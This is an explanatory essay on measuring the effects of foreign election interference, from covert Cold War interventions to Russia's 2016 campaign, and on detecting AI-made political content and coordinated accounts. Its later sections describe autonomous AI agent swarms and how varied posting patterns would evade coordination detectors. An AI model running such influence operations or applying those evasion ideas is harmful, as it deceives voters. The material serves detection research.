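When PEIG misses a covert intervention, the regression treats that election as one in which neither power intervened. Suppose that a foreign power secretly helped the incumbent in 10 of 100 elections coded this way and added 3 points to the incumbent's vote share each time. This raises the average incumbent's share across the 100 elections by 0.3 points, so a researcher who compares known cases of help for incumbents with this group will measure a true effect of 3 points as 2.7.

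If the hidden help went to challengers instead, the group's average would fall by 0.3 points and the same effect would look like 3.3 points. These errors should mostly cancel out in Levin's regression, because hidden help for incumbents makes known help for incumbents look weaker and known help for challengers look stronger by the same amount, and he has about as many cases of each.

Estimates of the average effect will be biased if researchers miss failures more often than successes, or the reverse. Imagine 20 secret interventions, of which ten added 6 points each and ten added nothing, so the true average is 3. If failed operations leave fewer traces, a researcher might find all ten successes but only five failures, and would estimate an average of 4. If failures cause scandals and successes stay quiet, the researcher might find all ten failures but only five successes, and would estimate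 an average of 2.

In *Persistent Failure?*, a review of research on foreign interventions since 1945, Malis, Querubin and Satyanath (2020) suspect that covert operations are more likely to enter the record when they succeed, or when they fail so spectacularly that they become public. We don't know which tendency is stronger, so we can't simply adjust Levin's covert estimate up or down.

Levin replies that sources outside the intervening governments' control revealed failures too. Mitrokhin's notes describe unsuccessful Soviet help for Indira Gandhi in India's 1977 election. A Senate investigation uncovered a failed American intervention in Iran in 1980, and an unauthorised memoir by Joseph Smith, a former CIA officer, described another in Indonesia in 1955. These cases are good evidence that failures can get into PEIG, but they don't show that failures get in as often as successes.

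Levin also simulated missing covert cases and describes the simulation in an online appendix. This kind of simulation can show how many missing cases would overturn a result, but the answer depends on what the researcher assumes about them. Adding cases at random would test for the 2.7-point kind of error, but it would test for hidden failures only if the simulated cases included more failures than the known ones.

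### A broader measure and a broader critique

Levin found no significant effect when he used the broader measure from Berger and colleagues, which also covers coups. He concludes from this that different methods of influence have different effects, and that researchers need a dataset devoted to elections.

There is little evidence that the broader measure gives a different result from PEIG. Its estimate is 2.28 points, with a standard error of 2.31, across 463 elections in 79 countries. The confidence interval runs from about −2.3 to 6.8, so PEIG's 3.19 points falls well within it. The estimate is also almost identical to PEIG's covert effect. The null result therefore neither contradicts Levin's finding nor shows that the broader kinds of influence leave votes unchanged.

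Malis and colleagues raise more fundamental doubts. Most of the studies they review find that foreign interventions fail to achieve their apparent goals, such as ending a war or spreading democracy. They mention Levin's vote effect as a possible exception, since an intervening government may only want its candidate in office, but they do not re-estimate it. On methods, they mainly criticize most researchers in the field, including Levin, for adjusting only for differences they can measure, even though governments decide to intervene because of what they expect to happen.

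They also point out that governments switch between methods. If the United States paid parties in some elections and used other kinds of pressure elsewhere, some of the elections without payments were still subject to American influence. The comparison would then partly measure payments against those other methods, and could make payments look less effective than they are.

Estimates can also miss the effect of expecting an intervention. Malis and colleagues discuss this problem mainly for civil wars, but it applies to elections too. A party that expects Washington to campaign against a radical candidate may nominate a moderate instead. That expectation has then changed who is on the ballot, but a dataset of interventions would not record the change.

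Some researchers find studies most convincing when circumstances happened to assign an intervention almost at random. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, for example, foreign observers didn't know enough about local politics to choose polling stations strategically. Susan Hyde could therefore compare observed with unobserved stations, and found that observation reduced the incumbent's vote share by about six per cent, presumably by preventing fraud. Such comparisons are rarely possible for secret help to a national campaign, because the help can reach the whole country at once and the people who direct it choose their targets carefully.

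Levin used the larger PEIG 2.0 dataset to repeat one key result, which the abstract does not identify, and found no shift in effects after the Cold War. More data would improve precision, but perhaps not enough to rule out zero effect. If covert cases grew by the same 37.4% as the whole dataset and the covert estimate stayed at 2.26 points, its standard error would shrink from 1.43 to roughly 1.2, and the interval would still just include zero. If the powers tended to back candidates who were already likely to win, more data would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

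### From the average to a single election

Levin illustrates his estimates by applying them to four real elections. In the West German election of 1972, the USSR intervened in favour of Chancellor Willy Brandt's Social Democrats. They won 45.8% of the vote and 230 seats, against 225 for the Christian Democrats. Levin subtracts about 2.2 points, his average for covert help, and concludes that without the intervention the Social Democrats would have lost by 216 seats to 236. He calls the effect decisive and thinks Brandt would probably have lost the chancellorship.

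But the 2.2 points are an average over covert interventions in dozens of countries, so they don't measure the effect on West German voters specifically. By Levin's seat figures, an effect of about 0.4 points would have erased the Social Democrats' lead. His interval for covert help starts below zero, so it includes effects too small to have mattered.

Even losing the full 2.2 points might not have removed Brandt from office. The Free Democrats, his coalition partners, held the remaining seats, and the two parties together would still have had a majority. Brandt had first become chancellor in 1969 with fewer seats than the Christian Democrats. So a shift in votes, the fourth of the five links, can be large without changing who governs.

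Levin applies the larger effect of overt interventions to Yugoslavia's presidential election in 2000, in which the United States openly supported Vojislav Kostunica against Slobodan Milošević. He estimates that without American help Kostunica would have led by only 46.5% to 43.4% in the first round instead of winning outright. In *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, Levin also quotes a leading figure in Kostunica's campaign who called the foreign support "critical". That person knew what the money paid for, but could not know better than anyone else how the election would have gone without it.

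Data from individual voters are more useful than national averages because they can show what each voter thought about the parties. This allows a closer comparison between voters who differ mainly in their reaction to the intervention. Levin's dissertation uses exit polls and similar data to examine four elections individually, including a survey from Israel's 1992 election, when the United States worked against Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir. This method works better for open interventions, because people can say whether a public threat affected them but can't report their reaction to a secret payment. At most, they can say whether they saw the leaflets or advertisements it paid for, and the voters who saw the most may be the ones the party was already targeting.

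Some covert operations show voters material that surveys can ask about, even if its source stays hidden. Russia's 2016 campaign in the United States included leaking hacked documents, so Levin (2020), in *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, could study it by combining PEIG's averages with surveys and Google search data.

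## What could be measured about Russia's 2016 social media campaign?

Besides leaking documents, Russia ran a social media campaign in 2016. Employees of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, posed as Americans on Twitter, Facebook and other platforms. US government investigators concluded that the agency wanted to help Donald Trump against Hillary Clinton and to deepen political divisions. Cross-national studies such as Levin's compare whole elections, but social media posts leave records that researchers can sometimes connect to individual voters. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) did this and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the agency's posts and how people voted.

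### Linking voters to posts

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April and late October 2016, and after the election asked them whether they had voted and for whom. The respondents had agreed to share their Twitter account names. Eady and colleagues looked up which accounts the respondents followed and collected everything those accounts had posted or retweeted in the eight months before election day, about 1.2 billion posts. Twitter later published a list of accounts it had traced to the Internet Research Agency, and the researchers searched the collected posts for any from those accounts.

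The survey was not designed to study Russian interference. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, said in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023) that they were lucky to have the data already. A team at Duke University had earlier used a survey from October 2017 in a similar way and also found no effects, but that survey took place almost a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

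"Exposure" in this research means only that a post could have appeared in someone's timeline, because Twitter never told researchers which posts people saw. Someone who follows ten accounts and logs in every day probably sees everything those accounts post, while someone who follows 10,000 and logs in once a month misses nearly all of it.

### Who received the posts

About 63% of the respondents had at least one of the agency's posts in their timeline. Scaled up to all American Twitter users, that is roughly 32 million people. Facebook estimated that the agency's content could have reached 126 million of its own users over two years.

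These totals are a poor guide to how much most people saw. About 15 people, 1% of the respondents, accounted for 70% of all exposures to the agency's posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. By the study's totals, each of those 15 people could have seen more than 30,000 of the posts in eight months, while the least exposed 90% could have seen about ten each. Exposure to posts from American news media and politicians was also uneven, but much less so. The top 1% accounted for 24% of exposures to news media posts and 37% of exposures to politicians' posts.

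In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about 4 of the agency's posts a day in their timelines, though the median respondent had none. By comparison, they had an average of 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the agency's posts as Democrats or independents did. Few of them followed a Russian account. Most of the posts reached them through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, and by election day retweets made up 75–80% of exposures. A researcher who counted only the agency's followers would have missed most of its audience.

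### What the estimates exclude

Eady and colleagues compared each respondent's answers from before the campaign and at its end, and tested whether people with more exposure had changed more. This removes confounding from fixed traits, such as lifelong loyalty to one party, but not from things that changed along the way. For example, a respondent who warmed to Trump over the summer might then have started following people who shared the agency's posts.

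The researchers estimated how the respondents would have voted if none of them had received any of the posts. The difference for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, slightly against him, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Two other measures each gave about −0.4 points. One used the respondents' ranking of the candidates just before the election, and the other also counted people who abstained or switched to a third party.

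The main interval excludes a gain for Trump of more than about 0.8 percentage points among these respondents, or a net 12 people out of 1,496. A gain of 0.7 points, roughly what experiments have found for ordinary campaign advertisements, falls within the interval.

Eady and colleagues compared this result with Trump's 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If Twitter users were also 21% of voters, and the posts worked equally well in every state, an effect at the top of the interval would mean a net 0.78% of Twitter users switched from Clinton to Trump. That would have widened his lead by about 0.3 points (0.21 × 0.78 × 2), which is too little to have decided Wisconsin.

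The results on attitudes are less informative. The survey asked people to place themselves and both candidates on scales for general ideology and eight issues, including tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border. This gave 18 outcomes, nine for people's own positions and nine for how far apart they thought the candidates were, which the researchers call perceived polarisation. The estimated relationships were about 0.05 standard deviations for positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation. (The standard deviation measures how widely the respondents' changes were spread.)

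Eady and colleagues also tested whether they could reject effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, and could for 17 of the 18 outcomes. If changes on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would rule out shifts of more than five points. This limit is loose, since the large field experiments on issue advertising they cite for comparison found effects of about 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of the limit.

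All these estimates depend on who received the posts. A committed Republican who already preferred Trump in April could not switch to him from Clinton, so heavy exposure among such people could hardly produce a measurable gain for Trump. Eady and colleagues got much the same result when they adjusted for the April preferences. But no adjustment could make up for the lack of heavily exposed Democrats and undecided voters, and the researchers accept that a campaign with a different audience might have had a different effect.

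### Facebook, missed accounts and the news

On Facebook, the agency seems to have put much of its effort into a different audience. Kathleen Hall Jamieson's *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016* (2019) reports that 40 of the agency's Facebook advertisements got more than 10,000 impressions in October 2016, and 28 of these targeted Black Americans. One appeal close to election day told them not to vote. If some Clinton supporters stayed at home because of messages like this, a study of Twitter would be unlikely to detect it. The writer Jack Holmes, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, compared the Twitter study to examining "a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River". He is right that the null result doesn't apply to Facebook, but this doesn't show that the Facebook posts worked.

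The researchers also relied on Twitter to identify the agency's accounts, and the company has not explained its method in detail. Posts from any account Twitter missed count as ordinary posts in the data. Errors like this, along with the uncertainty about what people actually saw, tend to make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Tucker describes the exposure figures as a maximum, because users could not have seen more of the known accounts' posts than their timelines contained, but the true effect could still be larger than the estimate.

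American news outlets also quoted the agency's Twitter accounts as if they belonged to real citizens, and Eady and colleagues could not tell who read those articles. Tucker thinks the articles could have mattered but warns against judging any one in isolation, because its readers saw many other news stories during the campaign.

The campaign may have had its largest effect after the election, by convincing Americans that it had worked and so weakening their trust in elections. Tucker told Hendrix that this was speculation.

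### Did the leaked emails matter?

The emails that Russian military officers stole from the Democrats reached voters largely through the news, so the Twitter study provides no evidence about their effect. Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the emails probably helped Trump win. Annenberg School for Communication's *In Cyberwar, Jamieson Argues Russians Helped Secure Trump's Victory* calls the conclusion of her 2018 book, *Cyberwar*, "likely".

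Her argument starts with the voters, up to one in eight of whom had not decided how to vote as the election approached. Research on earlier campaigns had found that the news affects which issues undecided voters weigh, and that a candidate tends to lose support when their coverage is more negative than their opponent's.

Jamieson then traces how the emails changed news coverage. At 3 p.m. on 7 October 2016, the US government announced that Russia had directed the hacking. About an hour later, *The Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump boasted about grabbing women. At 4:32 p.m., WikiLeaks began publishing emails from the account of John Podesta, who ran Clinton's campaign. Coverage of the emails soon displaced coverage of the government's announcement. Journalists usually described the emails as "leaks" from WikiLeaks, which obscured Russia's role. Nobody released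 a comparable collection of Trump's emails.

Jamieson points out that coverage of Clinton had already become more negative after 7 October, before the FBI director James Comey announced on 28 October that the bureau was looking again at her use of a private email server. The timing is important because many people blame her defeat on Comey's announcement, which can't explain a change that began before it. Even a small effect on voters could have changed the result. Trump's combined lead in the three decisive states was about 78,000 votes, so Clinton would have won if about half that number had switched sides in the right places.

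Some doubt that the coverage moved many votes. The Nation's *Here's Why the #PodestaLeaks Aren't Having Much Impact* (2016) argued during the campaign that the emails would only confirm what partisans already thought. More generally, *From Panic to Policy* (2024) calls the relationship between people's attitudes and the media they consume "murky, at best".

New York Journal of Books' review of *Cyberwar* adds a statistical objection. Political scientists had published 11 forecasts based on a few basic factors, such as the economy and the president's popularity. On average they gave Clinton 50.8% of the two-party vote, and she won 51.1%, so the leaks seem to have had no effect. But the individual forecasts ranged from 47.5% to 52.7%, far too widely to reveal a shift of a few tenths of a point. They also predicted the national vote, which Clinton won, rather than the result in the three states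 that decided the election.

Comey's announcement is a more serious rival explanation. The forecaster Nate Silver believed Clinton would almost certainly have won an election held on 27 October, as International Business Times' *Hillary Clinton would be president were it not for Comey email probe* reported. If so, three weeks of leaks had not yet been enough to defeat her. But the leaks could still have been decisive in combination with the announcement. If Clinton lost a state by 0.8 points, and the leaks and the announcement each reduced her margin there by one point, she would have won the state if either one had not happened.

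Nobody has managed to separate the effect of the WikiLeaks releases from that of the FBI investigation. Gilmour's *Here's how much WikiLeaks hurt Clinton* cites a FiveThirtyEight analysis in which they were the two main stories of the same month. Both reached the whole country at once, so there were no unexposed voters to use as a comparison. Jamieson has good evidence that the emails changed the news, but her evidence that such news changes votes comes from other elections. Readers who doubt that it applies to 2016 have little reason to accept her conclusion.

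### When agreement looks like influence

Some observational studies of social media report effects far larger than any in the Twitter data. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva, 2026) examines how users of X, formerly Twitter, influenced one another during a campaign about whether Moldova should move closer to the European Union or to Russia. It estimates that exposure to pro-European posts made a user's later posts 22 percentage points more likely to be pro-European. The equivalent estimate was about 25 points for both anti-European and anti-Russian posts. It was 52 points for pro-Russian posts, but only 21 of the 1,317 posts in that comparison came after exposure.

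The study was not designed to measure a covert campaign, and its definition of exposure makes influence hard to identify. A user counted as exposed to a stance if an author they had retweeted had expressed it earlier, but people mostly retweet authors they already agree with. This tendency of similar people to cluster together, called homophily, can look just like influence.

Suppose 1,000 users write one post each and never change one another's minds. Half of them support joining the EU. Supporters write a pro-European post 60% of the time, and non-supporters 10% of the time. Users count as exposed if they have retweeted a pro-European author, which 80% of supporters and 20% of non-supporters have done. The exposed group has 400 supporters and 100 non-supporters, who write 250 pro-European posts, a rate of 50%. The unexposed group has 100 supporters and 400 non-supporters, who write 100,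 a rate of 20%. Exposure appears to raise the rate by 30 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

Piras and colleagues try to correct for this problem by converting the text of users' posts, and of posts by the accounts they retweeted, into numerical summaries and comparing posts with similar summaries. This works if the summaries capture the hidden traits, such as political loyalty, that affect both whom people retweet and what they write, but the data can't show whether they do. The study's error margins don't address this uncertainty, because they only measure how much the results varied when the researchers reran the software from ten random starting points.

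Eady and colleagues could partly avoid this problem because they knew what each person thought before the campaign. The Moldovan data contain only posts, with no separate record of anyone's earlier opinions. About three-quarters of the posts on X were in English and only 7% in Romanian, so many of the people who wrote them may not have been Moldovan voters.

### Forced and chosen viewing

Experimenters can avoid homophily by randomly assigning what people see. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. One group's feed included videos by influencers who praise China, another's included videos from Chinese state media, and a third group saw only unrelated videos. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video to the end, while the rest could skip videos, as on the real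 TikTok.

A study needs more people if participants can skip the videos than if they must watch them, because many who can skip will see little of the footage, and the average effect should shrink. The researchers ran a pilot with 500 people and calculated from its results that they needed about 500 participants with forced viewing, or 6,000 with free choice, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so needing twelve times as many people implies an effect about three and a half times smaller (√12 ≈ 3.5), if everything else is equal.

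The full study did not show this reduction. On a four-point scale of favourability towards China, the influencers' videos raised opinions by 0.17 points with forced viewing and 0.21 with free choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One likely reason is that people did not avoid the pro-China influencers' videos, watching an average of 28% of each, compared with 20% of videos by popular entertainers. Effect sizes from a small pilot are also imprecise, as is any sample size calculated from them. State media videos lowered opinions of China by about 0.09 points under both conditions, but only the free-choice result was statistically significant.

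Incerti and colleagues also estimated that each extra minute of watching influencer videos raised favourability by about 0.1 points. They used only the differences in viewing time that came from the random assignment, because people who already liked China might have watched for longer.

This is good evidence that such videos can change opinions, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about covert influence, because the researchers had told participants beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government. The videos also had no detectable effect on whether people signed a petition condemning that government over the Tiananmen killings of 1989. And the researchers put the videos into people's feeds themselves, but found that pro-China influencers appear relatively rarely on the real TikTok.

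## Can AI-made political content and AI-run accounts be found and traced?

Eady and colleagues could measure who received the Internet Research Agency's posts only because Twitter had already identified the agency's accounts and published a list. Investigators of a new campaign have no such list. They can start by looking for signs that a machine made the content, or for accounts that behave too much alike. Either way, they still have to find out who is behind the campaign.

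### Recognising machine-made content

Most detection tools are classifiers, which learn from many examples of human and machine work and then score new items by which group they resemble. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), a study of American candidates, used the commercial text classifier Pangram. Pangram needs at least 70 tokens (words or pieces of words) and works best on more than 100 words of full sentences, so many social media posts are too short for it. Classifiers also go out of date as new models write differently, and people can rework machine text until it passes as human.

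A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider builds into its model's output. In one common design for text, a secret key selects half the vocabulary before each word, and the model picks words from that half more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. Human writers should use them about 50% of the time. If the model uses them 75% of the time, a 100-word text will contain about 75, and fewer than one human text in a million would reach that number by chance. A 20-word post would contain about 15, and roughly one human post in fifty has that many. Short posts are therefore hard to judge even with a watermark, and paraphrasing a text gradually destroys the pattern.

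Provenance labels are records attached to a file that show where it came from. Colorado, for example, requires AI-generated deepfakes to carry data on which tool made them and when. A screenshot of a labeled image does not include the record.

A watermark or AI label is strong evidence that content was made by AI. The absence of both is only weak evidence that a person made it, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and leave them out.

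### How many posts are AI-made?

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when AI-made posts are rare. Take one that flags 90% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and run it on 10,000 posts:

| | If 5% of posts are AI-made | If 0.5% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Human posts flagged | 190 of 9,500 | 199 of 9,950 |
| Share of flagged posts that are AI-made | 70% | 18% |

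The classifier is equally good in both columns, but in the second, a platform that deleted every flagged post would mostly delete posts written by real people.

It is easier to estimate the total. Call the true share of AI-made posts *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. The flagged share is then *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, and rearranging gives:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

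In the first column, the classifier flags 640 posts, or 6.4%, and (6.4 − 2) / (90 − 2) gives the correct 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Nobody can tell which 190 of the 640 flagged posts are mistakes, but the correction depends only on how many there are, which is fairly predictable across thousands of posts.

The correction works only if the error rates are right, and mistakes in them matter most when AI-made posts are rare. In the second column, the flagged share is 2.44%. A researcher who thought the false-alarm rate was 1% when it was really 2% would estimate that 1.6% of posts were AI-made, more than three times the true share.

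Published accuracy figures also depend on how common AI-made posts were in the test. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, report that their classifier's flags were correct 87–97% of the time in validation tests. Suppose half the posts in such a test were AI-made, and the classifier caught 90% of them, with 95% of its flags correct. It would then wrongly flag about 4.7% of the other posts. On a platform where only 5% of posts are AI-made, about half of the same classifier's flags would be wrong.

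### AI in American campaigns

Gueorguieva and colleagues compiled a list of 12,977 candidates who ran for offices from mayor to US senator between 2023 and 2025. They collected text and images from the campaign websites, X accounts and emails they could find. Pangram flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples as wholly or partly AI-made. A general-purpose AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images. The researchers did not correct either figure for classifier errors.

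The image figure is especially uncertain. The researchers tested the model on 340 images from an earlier study of election posts on X, half of them labelled as AI-made. The paper reports misses and false alarms as shares of all 340 images, which halves both rates. Recalculating each rate for its own half of the images shows that the model missed about a third of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged about 10.6% of the others. With these rates, the formula gives (6.1 − 10.6) / (67 − 10.6), or about −8%.

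Since a negative share is impossible, the model's false-alarm rate on campaign images must be lower than the test suggested. Some of its apparent mistakes may have been errors in the earlier study's labels. The measured rate is also imprecise, because it came from 170 images and has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 15%. If the true rate is about 6%, nearly every flagged campaign image could be a false alarm. If the model made no false alarms and caught two-thirds of AI-made images, the true share would be about 9%. The data are therefore compatible with any share from almost zero to about 9%.

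The measured rise in AI use is more reliable than the estimate for either year. A score combining text and images showed that AI use rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures. A constant false-alarm rate would inflate both years alike, so it could not produce this rise by itself. But a change in the kinds of images campaigns post could produce it, if the model wrongly flagged the new kinds as AI-made more often.

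Candidates almost never disclosed their use of AI. The researchers found a disclosure on only one website. They also checked 505 X posts with flagged images by hand and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform, though some of these images may have been ordinary photographs with nothing to disclose. State laws seem to have made little difference. Candidates subject to a law on AI in elections used about as much AI overall as others. Federal candidates used slightly less, which the researchers do not attribute to the laws. Most of the laws cover only deceptive content.

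Campaign spending records provide a rough check on the classifiers. Of 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, 48% had no flagged content. Most of the tools handled tasks such as phone calls and voter outreach, so this figure is not the classifiers' miss rate, but it does show that spending records and classifiers detect different uses of AI.

Unlike these candidates, who published under their own names, some operators hide their identities, and detecting AI is a poor way to find them. The Latin American think tank that Russian operatives secretly controlled relied mainly on original research by local employees, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Even a perfect classifier would have correctly identified most of its work as human-written.

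Knowing that a post was made with AI also doesn't help much in estimating how many people saw it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-generated posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. The company thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

### Accounts that act in step

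A campaign that relies on many accounts may be detectable from their coordinated behaviour, even if each post looks ordinary. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) looked for such coordination in about 793,000 videos related to the American election that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024.

They first linked each account to things it had used, such as an exact sequence of hashtags, a website or a five-minute window in which it had posted. Accounts that share many of these are similar, and rare ones count for more. Imagine that accounts A and B both used hashtag sequences X and Y, while account C used X and Z. If all sequences counted equally, the similarity of A and C would be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if X is popular and has a weight of 1, while Y and Z are rare and have weights of 3, it falls to 0.1. A and B still score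 1. (The score is the cosine of the angle between two accounts' lists of weights.)

Luceri and colleagues used the scores to connect similar accounts in a network. They then pruned the network, in some cases keeping only the 2% of accounts with the strongest connections to other well-connected accounts, and inspected the remaining clusters by hand. The manual inspection is essential because the top 2% would contain some accounts even if nobody on TikTok were coordinating.

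The hashtag network for August contained a cluster of 68 accounts that used identical hashtag sequences. Their usernames all began with the same presidential candidate's name. They posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and every video had the same "Team" caption in the corner. More than a third of the videos had synthetic voices. The researchers sorted the recordings by sound and found nine groups, each with its own type of voice. Another cluster, which promoted a website about a film on one of the candidates, grew from 16 accounts in August to 33 in September. TikTok seems to have removed only a small fraction of the accounts the study identified.

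So many matching details are good evidence that someone ran these accounts together, but they don't show who it was. It could have been a campaign contractor, a foreign operator or an enthusiastic supporter with cheap software.

Some clusters were coordinated but had little to do with politics. One sold merchandise to supporters of both parties. Another asked for donations to families in Gaza and added election keywords, probably so that more people would see the videos.

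Other signals grouped people who were not coordinating. Accounts that replied to the same users were committed partisans arguing with the other side, and they showed no sign of shared timing or material. Comments looked alike because people were reacting to the same news videos. Transcripts were even less useful because thousands of users had reposted the same clips, such as Donald Trump's rallies or Beyoncé's appearance at an event for Kamala Harris.

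Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* why TikTok is prone to such false positives. It encourages users to imitate and remix one another's videos, and a popular piece of music can connect videos on unrelated subjects. A search by description or music identifier can also miss copies, because someone who downloads a video and uploads it again may give it a new description, and TikTok will assign it a different music identifier. Wohlert and colleagues therefore compare several features at once, including speech, images, music and hashtags.

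Luceri and colleagues did not measure how often their method wrongly flags real users. They had no independent list of coordinated accounts to check against, but they set strict thresholds to keep such errors rare. Even if a method wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, it would flag about 238 of the 238,000 users in this study, more than three times the size of the 68-account cluster.

Links help trace campaigns across platforms because a web address is the same everywhere. Cinus and colleagues compared the links that accounts shared on X, Facebook and Telegram in May and June 2024, and found accounts that systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media on both Telegram and X. They also found that coordinated accounts used more AI-generated text than ordinary users on Telegram but less on Facebook, so AI-generated text is not a dependable sign of coordination.

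### When the accounts stop copying one another

The TikTok clusters stood out because their members repeated one another so exactly. Software agents built on language models don't have to repeat one another. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep partly stable identities, share information, adapt to the reactions they get and pursue a common influence goal with some autonomy. This definition excludes ordinary botnets (networks of automated accounts) and a person who uses ChatGPT to write posts for twenty fake accounts. In the most advanced swarms the paper describes, agents also revise their intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

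A little variation would defeat an exact match. If each agent picked five hashtags from a list of twenty and put them in random order, there would be about 1.9 million possible sequences (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), and two agents would almost never choose the same one. If each posted once a day at a random time, two agents would post in the same five-minute window on only one day in 288. Some operators may already be doing a simple version of this, since one of the September clusters on TikTok used a shorter, reordered version of another's hashtags.

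Investigators can look for similar meaning instead of identical wording, but this can also flag ordinary people who agree, since thousands of supporters of the same candidate make the same points. Lowering the similarity threshold would catch more agents that paraphrase one another, but also more of these people. This problem appeared in the TikTok comments even without a swarm.

The destination of a link and the history of an account are harder to disguise. A swarm that promotes a website has to send people there eventually. The TikTok accounts that advertised the film used several slightly different domains, but all of them led to the same page. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) links a set of X accounts partly because they all quoted the same post, were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. An operator could avoid recent creation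 dates by setting up accounts years in advance, at some expense.

Platforms have better evidence, such as shared devices, internet connections and phone numbers, but outside researchers usually can't see it. A model's provider could also notice that one customer is generating the posts for dozens of seemingly unrelated accounts, unless whoever runs the accounts also runs the model on their own computers.

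Researchers can test detectors on simulated campaigns, like those in *IO Factory* (2026). In a simulation they know which accounts are agents, so they can count both misses and false alarms. It is harder to know whether simulated users behave enough like real ones for these error rates to apply on a real platform.

### Who runs the accounts?

Similar behaviour can show that accounts are connected, but identifying who runs them usually requires evidence tied more directly to the operator, such as account records, payments, the infrastructure behind a website or leaked documents. Levin relied on this kind of evidence for his historical cases, and much of it became available only decades later. AI providers sometimes get it while an operation is still running.

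One of the two operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report posted comments on X claiming that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. To readers, the posts looked like Americans sharing real news stories, but OpenAI could see that the people behind them wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in English and connected through VPNs. They had also uploaded a report on their objectives and their plans to avoid detection by the platforms. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

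The same people used ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One report, about Facebook, recommended building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. An outsider could only have inferred this from the posts.

Providers can also recognise AI-made content more easily, because they can compare a post with what their own model wrote for a particular customer instead of guessing from its style. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI began with social media posts that ChatGPT had written, and these led it to a website whose articles its models had not produced.

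Internal documents can show a lot about who controls an organisation. CyberScoop reports that in the Latin American case, OpenAI concluded that the operatives probably ran the think tank, rather than just watching it or working for it, because their reports discussed its wages, hiring and firing.

The same documents are less reliable about results, and NPR notes that the operatives sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. In one partly corroborated case, they said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera. However, the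 claim that the operatives arranged the event rests on their own account.

Even with access to all these conversations, OpenAI often cannot name the operator. The Russian operatives asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. This suggests a connection but doesn't prove they worked for it, and OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific Russian agency. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation, which planted articles under fake journalists' names, looked like a commercial contractor's work, but could not identify the contractor or the client.

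Outsiders mostly have to trust the provider's account because they cannot inspect the conversations. This calls for some caution when the company has a stake in the subject. The June report covers criticism of data centres and false claims about ChatGPT's security, both of which affect OpenAI's business. In its favour, the report acknowledges that public concern about energy prices already existed and says that most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no visible engagement.

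### Grades for the operations that came to light

OpenAI put the June operations in Category One of Nimmo's Breakout Scale because it saw activity on a single platform and no sign that anyone else had picked up the material. Category Two operations are active on several platforms but show little sign of reaching real people. The Burke Institute campaign was at the lower end of Category Three, with activity on several platforms and some signs of a real audience. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

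The grade covers only what investigators can see. In another case, OpenAI put an operation's public posts at the low end of Category Two, but had too little evidence to grade its private attempts to deceive particular people. Grades can also depend on appearances. OpenAI had placed one operation in Category Three largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships". A year later, OpenAI (2025) found that the operation's main X account had only 172 followers.

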